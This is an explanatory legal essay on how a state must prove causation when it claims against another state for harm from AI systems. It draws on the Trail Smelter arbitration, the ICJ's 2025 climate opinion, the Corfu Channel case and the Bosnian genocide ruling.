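# Proving Causation When One State Claims Against Another for AI Harm

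## What must a state prove when it claims for harm that came from abroad?

State responsibility is the branch of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation and what it then owes. States have brought claims over smelter fumes, mines in a strait and a satellite that broke up over foreign soil. An AI system built in one country can also do damage in another, for instance by breaking into a hospital's computers or giving patients false medical advice. The state that says it was harmed is the claimant, and the state it blames is the respondent. The respondent will seldom have built the system itself, so the claimant will usually complain that the respondent failed to restrain the companies that did. To get compensation, the claimant must show a causal link between that failure and its loss.

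### The simple case: one smelter, one valley

Lawyers usually start from the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. A Canadian company ran a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the border. By 1930 the smelter was emitting close to 10,000 tons of sulphur a month, and the fumes travelled down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where they damaged crops and timber. In 1935 the two governments agreed by treaty to send the dispute to three arbitrators, who gave awards in 1938 and 1941. Both awards appear in *Trail smelter case* (1952), in the United Nations' series of arbitral decisions (UNRIAA).

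Lawyers still quote the 1941 award's finding that no state has the right to use its territory, or to permit others to use it, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, when the case is "of serious consequence" and "clear and convincing evidence" establishes the injury. Later practice extended this well beyond fumes into what is now the duty to prevent, or no-harm rule. Under this rule, a state must use due diligence to stop activities under its jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm abroad. Due diligence is a standard of conduct that requires a state to take care but not to guarantee the result.

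The arbitrators took the "clear and convincing" standard of proof from a United States Supreme Court case about sewage in New York Bay, in which one state wanted the court to control another's conduct. They used it when deciding whether to restrain the smelter in future. On compensation, their wording was less demanding, and they asked for "reasonable proof" of an injury, its cause and the damage due to it. Once a claimant had shown injury, the amount could be approximate, as long as it rested on a fair inference from the evidence.

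Even so, the United States recovered little. Canada paid $350,000 for damage before 1932, an amount recommended by a joint commission of the two countries and then fixed by the treaty. The United States claimed $2,100,011.17, including interest, for damage from January 1932 onward, and the tribunal awarded $78,000, less than 4 per cent of the claim. The United States claimed another $34,807 for October 1937 to October 1940 but got nothing, because it had not proved that fumes had harmed any crop or tree in those years.

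Most of the shortfall came from problems with evidence and causation. American experts blamed sulphur dioxide for the poor state of the forests, while Canadian experts blamed insects, disease, drought, careless logging and fire. An older smelter on the American side had also emitted sulphur until it closed in 1921. Witnesses for both governments thought that surface winds carried the gas, but the tribunal rejected this theory because automatic recorders showed the gas reaching places many miles apart almost simultaneously, often in the early morning. No likely surface wind could do that. The tribunal concluded that the gas travelled in the upper air and came down when the rising sun heated the valley and mixed the layers of air.

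After settling the mechanism, the tribunal assessed each kind of loss separately. It accepted that harvests had been reduced and estimated the loss from gas records, weather data and crop yields inside and outside the affected area. It found no proof of damage to orchards, to livestock or to property in the town of Northport. The tribunal was sure that fumes were partly why young pines and firs were not replacing the old ones, but it could not separate the effect of the fumes from that of fires and logging. It allowed for this "to some extent" in its $16,000 timber award, without explaining how much.

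The United States also asked for the cost of its own investigations. The tribunal refused, distinguishing money spent on repairing damage from money spent on finding its cause. The ruling rested largely on the wording of the treaty, so it does not settle the matter for other claims. Still, a state that has paid for months of computer forensics after an AI-assisted attack cannot count on getting that money back.

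The Trail Smelter case has a large gap as a precedent for AI. Canada had accepted responsibility in the treaty, and the treaty's question was about "damage caused by the Trail Smelter", so the arbitrators traced harm from the smokestack to the field. They did not have to decide what the Canadian government should have done about the smelter, or whether the crops would have survived if it had. In 1941 they held Canada responsible in international law for the smelter's conduct, but in a single sentence with almost no reasoning. A claimant in an AI case would have to prove what the other government should have done and that doing it would have prevented the harm.

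### The steps of a claim

Without such a treaty, a claimant can ask for a remedy only if it establishes an obligation, conduct attributable to the respondent state, a breach, an injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. The usual reference for these steps is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) by the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily.

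The Articles set out the consequences of breaking an obligation, but the obligations themselves come from other rules. For AI, the most likely source is the duty to prevent. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that both this duty and a principle from the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case cover AI. In that case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. On their reading, a state must act on what it knows or should know, even when the harmful acts are those of private parties. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* is more cautious, saying that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow AI agents, systems that act without continuous human supervision, to be developed and deployed on their territory. The discussion below assumes that the duty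 to prevent applies to the AI harm at issue, though lawyers dispute this.

The claimant must next prove attribution, which means showing that the conduct counts as the state's. Under Article 2, a wrongful act is an action or omission that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. A private developer's conduct is normally not attributable to the state. The main exceptions are companies that exercise governmental authority or act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The software's autonomy does not change this, since Just Security describes the actions of AI agents as "not directly attributable to a state". The claimant must therefore identify an omission by the state itself, such as failing to pass a law, require testing, send an inspector, or take a model it knew to be dangerous off the market.

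A state can commit a wrongful act by omission, so a claim can rest on its failure to regulate a developer. Causation is harder to prove in such a claim. If the developer's conduct were the state's own, the claimant would only have to show that the model caused the loss. When the wrong is a failure to regulate, the claimant must also show that regulation would have changed what the developer did, and that this change would have prevented the loss.

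Harm alone does not prove a breach, because a respondent that took proper care has kept its obligation, however bad the outcome. The International Law Commission also notes that a state can breach some obligations by failing to take precautions, even if no harm results. The state would then have to end any continuing wrongful act (the duty of cessation), but it would have no loss to compensate.

Injury includes material damage, which a court can value in money, and moral damage, such as pain or the loss of relatives. It excludes the abstract concerns of a state that the breach did not individually affect. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990, which followed the sinking of a Greenpeace ship by French agents in New Zealand, the tribunal found that France's breach of a later agreement had caused New Zealand damage of a "moral, political and legal nature", without any financial loss.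 A government might claim similar damage if a foreign AI agent entered its confidential systems, even if the agent took nothing of value.

Dinah Shelton explains that once a claimant has identified the duty and shown the breach, causation determines which states suffered injury and how much of that injury calls for reparation. Reparation takes the form of restitution, compensation or satisfaction (an apology, for example). Its measure comes from a 1928 judgment over a factory at Chorzów. The respondent must restore the situation that would "in all probability" have existed without the wrongful act. To apply that formula, a court must consider what would have happened without the breach, so causation determines how much reparation the respondent owes as well as whether it owes any.

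A claimant state also cannot recover losses it could have avoided by taking reasonable steps to limit them. Respondents in AI cases will rely on this rule, because victims of computer attacks have often failed to fix known weaknesses.

### Two meanings of "caused"

Article 31 obliges the responsible state to make full reparation for the injury "caused by" its wrongful act. This requires both factual causation, meaning that the wrongful act made a difference, and legal causation, meaning that the link between act and injury is close enough for the law to require reparation. The Commission describes factual causation in its commentary as "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for reparation.

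In Trail Smelter, the tribunal rejected claims on grounds of both factual causation and remoteness. Some land near the border had perhaps lost soil and its capacity to hold water, but the tribunal could not tell whether fumes or fire had killed the trees that protected it, so the claim failed on the facts. Businesses, including shops, claimed that they had lost trade because fumes had made their customers poorer. The tribunal found no adequate proof of that either, and said that such damage, "even if proved", was too indirect and remote to support an award. The joint commission's 1931 report, as reprinted by the United Nations, had drawn much the same line, allowing compensation for damaged property but not for lost trade or professional income.

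Suppose a state does not require testing of AI models. A developer there releases a model that is good at finding security holes, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital abroad. The hospital pays to rebuild its systems, and a pharmacy next door loses a month's customers. To prove factual causation, the claimant state must show that testing would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have withheld or restricted the model, and that the criminal would have failed without it. Even then, the hospital's costs must be closely enough connected to the respondent state's failure to require testing. The pharmacy's losses closely resemble those of the shopkeepers in the Columbia valley.

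The International Law Commission declined to give a single formula for how close the link between breach and harm must be. Its commentary mentions directness, foreseeability and proximity, and adds that it may matter whether the state caused the harm deliberately, or whether the harm is of the kind that the broken rule exists to prevent. This last consideration should help claimants here, since the duty to prevent is meant for cases where a private actor in one state injures another state.

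The International Court of Justice has settled on a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal nexus, and the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has adopted the same standard. *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*, an article in the British Yearbook of International Law, argues that a foreseeability test would better serve the purposes of this body of law. In the hospital example, the choice of test could decide the case. Several people's decisions lie between the missing law and the locked computers, which makes the link look indirect. But if government testers had warned that criminals would use such models this way, the harm was easy to foresee. A foreseeability test can also hurt a claimant. If an AI agent does something nobody predicted, the harm may be quite direct and still fail the test.

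### Who contributes to an AI harm

The fumes from Trail came from one known source and travelled directly through the air to the farms. The chain of events behind an AI harm usually involves several companies and people, often in different countries, and each is under the jurisdiction of a state that might have imposed rules.

| Actor | What it contributes | What its state could have required |
|---|---|---|
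| Chip and cloud suppliers | Computing power to train and run the model | Checks on customers, limits on exports or access |
| Developer | The model, its safeguards and the decision to release it | Testing before release, monitoring, incident reports |
| Company that deploys the model | The product, and its connections to tools and data | Human oversight, limits on what the system can do |
| User or attacker | The instruction or the misuse | Criminal law and policing |
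| Victim | Its own security, good or bad | Security rules for essential services |

The victim's regulator will usually be the claimant state, so the claimant may find its own record under examination.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives an example that involves no attacker. A firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an openly released American model, and the chatbot gives out wrong health information. Tran considers the local firm's liability fairly clear and the American developer's unsettled. Tran is writing about companies, but the same difficulty applies to states. If the firm's home state claimed against the United States, it would be complaining about the developer's remote contribution to a harm caused more directly by a firm that the state itself regulated.

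Sometimes it is hard even to identify the respondent state. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to tie a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. This is a real problem with openly released models, which anyone can copy, alter and run in private. It applies less to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) when the developer keeps the model on servers it controls. Such developers are few, their home states are known, and their records may show who used the model and for what.

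The respondent can point to any other actor in the chain and argue that the harm would have happened anyway through someone else, or that a user's or attacker's decision was an intervening act, meaning later conduct that comes between the wrongful act and the harm. Arguing that other states were also at fault helps it less, because under the Articles each state answers for its own conduct, and one state's responsibility does not exclude that of others for the same injury. This principle was tested much more severely in 2025, when the International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on climate change.

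## How did the 2025 climate opinion treat harm caused by many states?

Every state emits greenhouse gases, and every state suffers from the resulting warming. A state that loses a harbour to rising seas can therefore attribute the loss to the emissions of nearly two hundred other states, and partly to its own. Some governments argued that this made the law of state responsibility very hard, if not impossible, to apply to climate change. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main judicial body of the United Nations, disagreed with them in its July 2025 climate opinion.

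The case began in 2019, when students in an environmental law class at the University of the South Pacific wrote to Pacific governments asking them to take the matter to the Court. Vanuatu took up the idea and built a coalition behind it. In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the judges what states must do to protect the climate from human emissions, and what the legal consequences are for states whose acts and omissions have caused it significant harm. Ninety-nine states made submissions, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) calls the overall participation record-breaking.

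The ICJ's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) is an advisory opinion, so it is not binding. The proceedings had no claimant or respondent, and the Court did not say whether any particular state had broken the law. But the rules it described already bind states, and the judges answered unanimously, so a later court would want a good reason to depart from their answers.

The Court concluded, as a preliminary matter, that the climate treaties do not displace the general law of state responsibility. Some states had argued that the treaties' own mechanisms for loss and damage did so, but the Court found no sign in the relevant articles of the Paris Agreement that the parties had intended this. The general rules apply to every kind of wrongful act unless states have clearly agreed on special ones. States have not agreed on special rules for AI, so the general law would also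 govern a claim over an AI system.

### Activities too small to matter alone

The Court addressed cumulative harm as a matter of breach before it reached causation. It concluded that the duty to prevent harm extends to global environmental concerns, rejecting some states' argument that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, as in the Trail Smelter case, and not a global, cumulative process. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court had already said that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond any state's control.

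The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, which depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In paragraph 276, the Court held that a risk can be significant when the harm comes from the combined effect of acts by several states, and by private actors under their jurisdiction, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share. If the Court had applied the test to one power station at a time, almost every emitter would have escaped the duty, because no single station warms the planet noticeably. States must also assess how the activities they control will combine with others. Here the Court drew on a 2024 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which had pointed out that activities that are minor in isolation can be significant in combination.

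In the next paragraph, the judges accepted that the risk to the climate comes from all emitting activities together, not from any specific one. They added that an activity can trigger the duty even if it is environmentally insignificant by itself. A respondent therefore cannot answer an allegation of breach merely by showing that its own industry contributed little. It can raise the point again when the claimant seeks compensation, because the judges did not settle in these paragraphs how small a share is too small to compensate.

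How much care the duty demands depends on the circumstances, and more capable states must do more. The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, has put the risk beyond dispute. States must make and enforce rules for private companies as well as public bodies, assess the effects of particularly significant projects, and sometimes consult other states.

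A claimant in an AI case could not rely on the stringent standard without evidence of danger about as strong as the evidence on climate change. The Court's remarks on precaution may help it more. The Court said that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, and that it should not put off cost-effective measures against serious damage until the science is certain.

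All of this concerns environmental harm. To apply it to an attack on a hospital's computers, a claimant would have to argue that the environmental duty is one branch of the wider principle in the *Corfu Channel* case. The opinion offers some support for that argument, since the Court traces the environmental duty back to that case.

### The wrong is the breach, not the emission

The ICJ began its discussion of responsibility, at paragraph 421, by conceding most of the facts that the sceptical states relied on. It accepted that no single activity produces the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air, that the gases cause harm collectively, and that natural sources add to them. It also accepted that all states contribute, though in very different amounts.

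The court then distinguished legal attribution from scientific attribution, which is climate scientists' term for weighing the causes of an event such as a heatwave. The sceptical states had argued that little could be attributed to a government, because emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself unlawful and private actors do much of the emitting.

The Court replied that the wrongful act is the breach of an obligation to protect the climate, not the emission itself. A state may commit such a breach by failing to take appropriate action, for instance through the exploration licences it grants or the subsidies it pays for fossil fuels. When private companies produce the emissions, the claimant attributes to the state its own failure to regulate them with due diligence. Whether the companies' conduct is also attributable to the state "does not arise". The judges cited two of the Court's earlier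 cases for this, one about pulp mills on the River Uruguay and one in which Iran had failed to protect the American embassy in Tehran from militants.

This reasoning applies to AI with little adjustment, but it also makes causation harder to prove later. In paragraph 429, the Court said that science can determine each state's total contribution to global emissions, past and present. It pointed to the reports that states file under the UN climate convention, IPCC data by region and European Commission figures by country. But it repeated that emissions are not in themselves the wrong, so a state's total is not the number a claimant needs.

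Suppose a state emitted 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and would have emitted 70 million if it had regulated with proper care. Its breach accounts for the other 30 million. The 100 million is measured, but the 70 million is a judgment about what good regulation would have achieved and does not appear in any inventory. Caroline Foster notes in *Room to Sue?*, a working paper on the opinion, that not all of a state's emissions will be unlawful.

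The Court also left open when states' obligations began and how to date a breach that builds up over decades. Some participants had wanted it to rely on the rules for continuing wrongful acts, or for wrongs that consist of many acts taken together, but it treated these as matters for a concrete case. The dates matter because, according to IPCC figures that the Court quotes elsewhere in the opinion, about 58 per cent of all human emissions between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came before 1990. If the relevant duties began only once governments understood the danger, much of that share would fall outside any claim.

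### Separate claims against separate wrongdoers

The sceptical states also argued that, even if each government answers for its own omissions, the law could not sort out who owed what to whom when many governments had injured many others over a long period. The Court disagreed, though it accepted that the number of states involved may make it harder to determine whether, and how far, one state's breach caused the harm.

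The opinion relied on *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a case about Uganda's part in a war with many participants. In its 2022 judgment on reparation in that case, the Court said that when several actors' conduct combines to cause an injury, a court should in certain situations assign each of them responsibility for part of the injury. The opinion drew two practical rules from this. An injured state may invoke the responsibility of any state whose wrongful act damaged the climate, without proceeding against the others. Where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the claimant may hold any of them responsible for it.

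So a state injured by an AI system could claim against only one of the governments involved, whether the developer's, the cloud provider's or the attacker's. It is less clear how much that state would have to pay. The 2022 judgment also recognised that a single state may sometimes have to make full reparation, but the Court did not quote that passage in 2025. The lawyers Federica Paddeu and Miles Jackson take the choice of quotation to imply some division of reparation among the responsible states, as Niklas Reetz reports in Verfassungsblog's *State Responsibility and the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025).

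A claimant that sues only one state may also face a procedural objection. Under the *Monetary Gold* principle, named after a 1954 judgment, the Court will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the legal position of a state that is not before it. Foster expects that respondents might raise this objection, and that its success would depend on the issues in the case. A claim that one government failed to regulate its own industry seems fairly safe, because the Court could decide it without ruling on any other state's conduct. The objection would be more likely to succeed if the Court had to divide a loss among a dozen responsible states and eleven of them were absent.

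### Neither impossible nor presumed

The opinion discusses causation in only six paragraphs, 433 to 438. The ICJ first confirms that a state is responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not", and that a claimant must prove causation only when it seeks reparation for particular damage.

Some participants said that climate change is so diffuse that no one can ever prove causation. Others wanted the Court to presume causation, so that a claimant would only have to show a breach and a loss, and the respondent would have to disprove the connection between them. The Court found neither view convincing and answered each with a sentence from the 2022 *Armed Activities* judgment.

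In response to the claim of impossibility, the 2025 climate opinion restated the rule that a state does not escape reparation merely because other causes also contributed to the harm. Otherwise, each wrongdoer would be better off as more states joined in, and no state would have to repair the most widespread wrongs.

The Court's only argument against the presumption was that causation is a necessary element of reparation, which a court cannot take for granted. Under the presumption, a state that had broken its obligations would have had to prove that its breach played no part in a given cyclone on the other side of the world, which it could hardly do. In practice, any state in breach would have owed some reparation to every state with storm damage.

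The Court placed its existing standard, the "sufficiently direct and certain" causal nexus, between the two positions. It had used the phrase in 2018, when it ordered Nicaragua to compensate Costa Rica for environmental damage in a border area, and again in *Armed Activities*. The Court repeated its remark from *Armed Activities* that the nexus may vary with the rule broken and with the nature and extent of the injury, and therefore considered the standard flexible enough for climate change.

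The judges then split the inquiry into two questions. If a state's main port flooded, for example, a court would first ask whether the flood, or the trend towards more floods, was due to human-caused climate change. Science can often answer this, and the judges cited the IPCC's evidence on heatwaves, flooding and drought. The court would also have to ask how far the damage was due to a particular state or group of states. The judges said only that a claimant must establish this second link in the individual case, from the evidence.

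The Court did not set a minimum share below which a state's contribution would not count. It also did not say whether the claimant must show that the port would have stayed dry without the respondent's breach, which the claimant almost certainly could not show for any single emitter. And it did not explain how to convert a share of emissions into a share of the repair bill. It closed by saying that the causal link is "more tenuous" than with local pollution, but not impossible to establish.

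Reetz, in Verfassungsblog, takes that last passage to suggest that a more tenuous link can be enough. The wording supports a more modest reading at least as well, in which a tenuous link does not rule out a claim but the threshold for causation stays the same. The Court went on to say that the tenuousness "merely means" that a claimant must establish the link in each case. A claimant in an AI case could cite the passage against a respondent who argues that long causal chains never count, but it would be unwise to cite it as proof that its own chain is short enough.

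### Remedies that need no proof of damage

Because responsibility does not depend on damage, a state can obtain some remedies without proving causation. The ICJ held that states owe their obligations to protect the climate to the international community as a whole (obligations *erga omnes*), because all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Each party to the climate treaties likewise owes its treaty obligations to all the other parties. Any state may therefore complain of a breach of the customary duty, even if it has lost nothing, but it can then ask for less than an injured state can.

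| Remedy | An injured state | An uninjured state | Must the claimant prove that the breach caused damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessation of a continuing wrongful act | May claim it | May claim it | No |
| Assurances and guarantees of non-repetition | May claim them where circumstances require | May claim them where circumstances require | No |
| Reparation (restitution, compensation or satisfaction) | May claim it for itself | May claim it only in the interest of injured states or other beneficiaries | Yes |

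The General Assembly asked specifically about small island states and other states specially affected by climate change. The Court replied that the law of responsibility gives them the same remedies as any other injured state, and that their special position could matter only under the rules that set states' obligations. Papadaki (2026) doubts that the Assembly meant its question so narrowly, and Judge Yusuf made a similar objection in his separate opinion.

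Cessation could be a substantial remedy. Under paragraphs 447 and 448, a state in continuing breach may have to revoke the laws and administrative measures that make up the wrongful act, and use all the means at its disposal to cut emissions as far as needed to comply with its obligations. Foster gives the example of a state that has to cancel oil and gas licences. Judge Bhandari wanted the Court to say more specifically that cessation generally requires states to stop practices that directly contribute to emissions and to adopt policies for deep and immediate cuts.

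The equivalent in an AI case would be an order that the respondent begin testing models or withdraw an approval it should never have given. A government worried about the next incident may care more about such an order than about compensation for the last one. Uninjured states would find it harder to join such a claim than a climate claim, because the Court based the *erga omnes* character of the climate obligations on shared commons such as the atmosphere, and a hospital's patient records are not a commons. The hospital's own state could claim as an injured state without relying on the *erga omnes* doctrine.

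### Objections from judges and scholars

The judges voted unanimously and attached twelve separate opinions and declarations. Judge Nolte's declaration is the most important of these on causation and compensation. He warned of "false hopes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog) that litigation could supplement the financial transfers and loss-and-damage remedies in the climate treaties. He also criticized the Court's statement that science can determine each state's contribution. According to Foster, he reasoned that where states have caused harm collectively, a court would need to divide the compensation among all those responsible.

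That last point explains much of his pessimism. If a respondent owes only its own share, a claimant that wins against a country responsible for 1 per cent of the wrongful emissions recovers about 1 per cent of its loss, after a case that may have required years of scientific evidence. To recover most of the loss, it would have to win against many states, and would first need a court with jurisdiction over each of them.

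Foster draws the same practical lesson, citing Nolte. Newspapers had announced that countries could now sue each other over climate change, and she thinks expectations should come down. A cautious claimant might hope for a formal declaration that the respondent broke the law, and possibly for an inexact lump sum. She is less pessimistic about causation at a general level. She argues that, on the Court's reasoning, a claimant could show that certain states' conduct has contributed to destructive weather, and that this "core" link might support some compensation even if the exact extent of the damage is unclear. The Court did not say this explicitly. It follows from reading the paragraphs on causation together with the later ones on uncertain damage, but a respondent would argue that the later paragraphs relax only the proof of the amount, not the proof of the link.

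Reetz argues in Verfassungsblog that the Court handled causation in a "confident yet cursory manner" and passed over the difficult details. Judge Yusuf also criticised the superficial treatment of important issues. In the Court's defence, the General Assembly had not asked about any particular state, and without a respondent or specific damage to consider, the judges had no facts on which to test a rule about each state's share of responsibility.

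Reetz also criticizes the Court for considering harm to the climate system in its passages on the duty to prevent, but only harm to states and individuals in its passages on causation. If harm to the climate system were enough for reparation, a claimant would not have to prove that climate change caused a given flood, only that the respondent contributed to climate change. But this raises the question of who should receive the money, since no state owns the atmosphere. The Court did award compensation for damage to the environment as such in the 2018 case, but that damage was to Costa Rica's own territory.

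Benoit Mayer (2026) raises the most thorough doubts about causation in *Victims in Climate Litigation*. He argues that no individual is, in a strict legal sense, the victim of one state's failure to limit its emissions. He divides the causal chain into three links and finds each weak.

The link between a person's injury and a physical event is weak because who suffers depends largely on exposure, poverty and preparation. A German court accepted that a Peruvian farmer might in principle have a claim against the power company RWE over the risk of a flood from a glacial lake, but rejected the claim on the facts, partly because local authorities could control the lake's level. The link between the event and climate change is weak, in Mayer's view, partly because the results of attribution studies depend on how researchers frame the question. The link between climate change and one defendant's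 wrong is weak because each defendant's contribution is so small. An Australian court rejected a claim by Torres Strait Islanders because it held that their government's contribution to their losses was too small to measure.

He compares the problem to a government that stops funding basic medical research. The decision harms society because more people will probably die, but nobody can attribute a particular patient's death to it without knowing which projects would have gone ahead, what they would have discovered, and whether the resulting treatment would have worked on that patient.

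The comparison suits AI because failures to regulate it come in both kinds. If a government's own testers report that a model can break into hospital systems, the government lets the developer release it anyway, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital, the causal chain from the government's omission to the victim is fairly short. But if lax rules make every model on the market slightly less safe, and incidents rise by a tenth worldwide, each victim is in the same position as the patient.

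Mayer confines his argument to individuals, which is an important limit for claims between states. He takes no position on whether states can be victims, and notes that adding up the harm to a group could ease some of the difficulties. Doing so should strengthen his first link in particular. Whether one resident loses a house in a flood depends on many accidents, but if floods become more frequent along a whole coast, some houses will be lost, and the state can count them. Adding up the harm doesn't help with the last link, because one respondent's breach remains a small part of the total whether the claimant is an individual or a state.

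He does not think that the absence of victims rules out climate litigation. Some legal systems let associations sue in the public interest, and courts can grant remedies other than compensation, such as an order to make up for excess emissions. His reasoning differs from the Court's, but his conclusion is much the same as the one it reached through its rules on cessation.

### The opinion in use

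Lawyers have treated the July 2025 opinion as one of a set. IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026), a legal textbook supplement, groups it with the 2024 opinion on the law of the sea and one that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also gave in July 2025. All three courts concluded that action on climate change is a legal obligation. In August 2026 a request for a fourth opinion was pending before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights.

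In February 2026 ClientEarth (2026), an environmental law charity, published notes on using the opinion in court, with chapters on companies' conduct, the financing of polluting projects and governments that weaken their environmental rules. Such cases depend mostly on the Court's account of what states must do. For example, a claimant that wants a government to restore a repealed regulation can rely on the "stringent" standard of care and need not prove what share of a flood the government caused.

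In April 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) assessed the opinion's effect on negotiations and litigation and described an "implementation gap". It found that the outcomes of COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025, diverged significantly from what the Court had said, but it still expected the opinion to be a lasting point of reference.

A court will decide how much of the damage one state caused only when another state brings a claim for its own losses, and that claim needs a court with jurisdiction. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have consented. Some high-emitting states, including Australia, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom, have accepted its jurisdiction in advance through a standing declaration, as Verfassungsblog points out. Against the others, a state without a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction may be left with countermeasures, which are normally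 unlawful steps that an injured state may take to press a wrongdoer into compliance. The injured state does not have to persuade a judge first, but it acts at its own risk if it has misjudged the law.

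## When has a state caused harm by failing to prevent it?

A government's inaction, unlike sulphur fumes, leaves no traces that an expert can measure. To decide whether an omission caused a loss, a court has to ask whether the claimant would still have suffered the loss if the state had done its duty. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Nollkaemper (2024), in *Causation Puzzles in International Climate Litigation*, treats it as one of the two main causal tests in the ICJ's case law, alongside the "sufficiently direct and certain" causal nexus. On this view, the but-for test deals with factual causation and the nexus with legal causation, though the judges have sometimes conflated the two.

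The but-for test is harder to apply when a third party did the damage, because the court has to predict how that party would have responded to the state's efforts. Nollkaemper argues that judges fit the causal test to the obligation that the state broke, so no single standard covers every omission. A claimant in an AI case can therefore choose among several precedents, which lead to quite different results.

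### Knowing of a danger and giving no warning

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The Royal Navy had swept the route for mines and thought it safe. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Albanian coast, and the other destroyer, *Volage*, struck another while towing her. Both ships got back to port, but the United Kingdom counted 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines loose in the same channel.

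The United Kingdom tried to prove that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The International Court of Justice, in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), found the evidence too weak for such a serious charge and concluded that nobody knew who had laid them. The claim then depended on whether Albania had known about the mines.

The judges held that a state's control over its waters does not prove that it knew what happened in them, and does not shift the burden of proof. But that control keeps the victim from collecting evidence there, so the judges allowed the victim "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

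Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Its coastal forces had watched the channel closely since May 1946, when they fired towards two British cruisers, and in the days before the explosions look-outs had orders to report every movement. After the British found the minefield, Albania protested about the minesweepers in its waters but never about the mines, and it opened no investigation. It would probably have complained about the mines if it had only just learned that someone else had laid them.

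The rest of the evidence concerned what the look-outs could have seen. The Court's naval experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area, and the nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts had a small, blacked-out motor ship sail past a look-out post. They could hear its engine at 1,800 metres and see the ship at up to about 1,900 metres. They concluded that coastguards keeping a normal look-out must have noticed the minelaying, and the Court inferred that Albania had known of it.

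Albania should therefore have notified ships of the minefield and warned the British squadron. If the mines had been laid only the night before the explosions, a general notice might have been impossible. Albania could still have warned the squadron directly, because a look-out post reported the warships at about 13:00 and the first explosion came just before 14:55. Albania attempted neither warning, and the Court held it responsible for the explosions and the loss of life. The Court also found that Albania had to pay compensation, but left the amount to later proceedings.

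The judges in the Corfu Channel case never discussed causation separately, and they hardly needed to. The mines were already in the water, so the judges did not have to guess how the minelayers would have reacted to an Albanian protest. Albania's warning would have gone to the ships in danger, and a captain who hears of mines ahead will almost certainly turn round.

### A breach without compensation

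In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces massacred Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In a case brought by Bosnia and Herzegovina, the International Court of Justice (2007) decided that Serbia had neither committed this genocide nor been complicit in it. The Court also held, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had broken its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide.

The duty to prevent genocide, like the duty to prevent transboundary harm, is a duty of conduct. The Court said in paragraph 430 that a state breaches it by manifestly failing to take measures that were within its power and "might have contributed" to preventing the genocide. Proving that its best efforts would have failed is no defence. The Court reasoned that this is generally hard to prove, and that several states acting together might have succeeded where one would have failed. A claimant could use the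 second reason to answer a government that excuses its lax AI rules by pointing to equally lax rules elsewhere.

The authorities in Belgrade had close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs. A European Union negotiator told President Milošević on 14 July that he was seriously concerned. The Court held that a state breaches the duty if it was aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger of genocide. It did not find that the authorities in Belgrade knew genocide was imminent, but Serbia could not show that it had taken any step to prevent it.

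To decide on compensation, the judges had to ask whether Serbia could have averted the genocide, a question they had called irrelevant to breach. In paragraph 462 they held that Bosnia could prove causation only if they could conclude "with a sufficient degree of certainty" that the genocide would in fact have been averted if Serbia had obeyed the law. They could not conclude this because, although Serbia had means of influence that it should have used, nobody had shown that those means would have been enough. The judges declared that Serbia had broken the Convention but awarded Bosnia no money.

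The two rulings are consistent, since a state can fail in its duty without that failure affecting the outcome. Serbia made no attempt at prevention, so nobody could observe how the Bosnian Serb commanders would have responded, and the Court resolved that doubt against the claimant. The uncomfortable result is that a government that does nothing may be less likely to owe compensation than one that makes a half-hearted effort and leaves a record of how the perpetrators reacted.

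The Court also did not consider whether Serbia should pay partial compensation for failing to take a chance, perhaps a good one, to save lives. This may be partly because Bosnia, in its pleadings, had asked for compensation on the basis that Serbia itself had committed genocide.

A claimant in an AI case has some room to argue for a less strict test of causation. In paragraph 429 of the 2007 ruling, the judges said that their account of the duty to prevent under the Genocide Convention was not general law for every duty to prevent. The Court relied on that reservation in 2022, when Uganda cited the 2007 ruling in its own defence.

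### When the respondent must disprove causation

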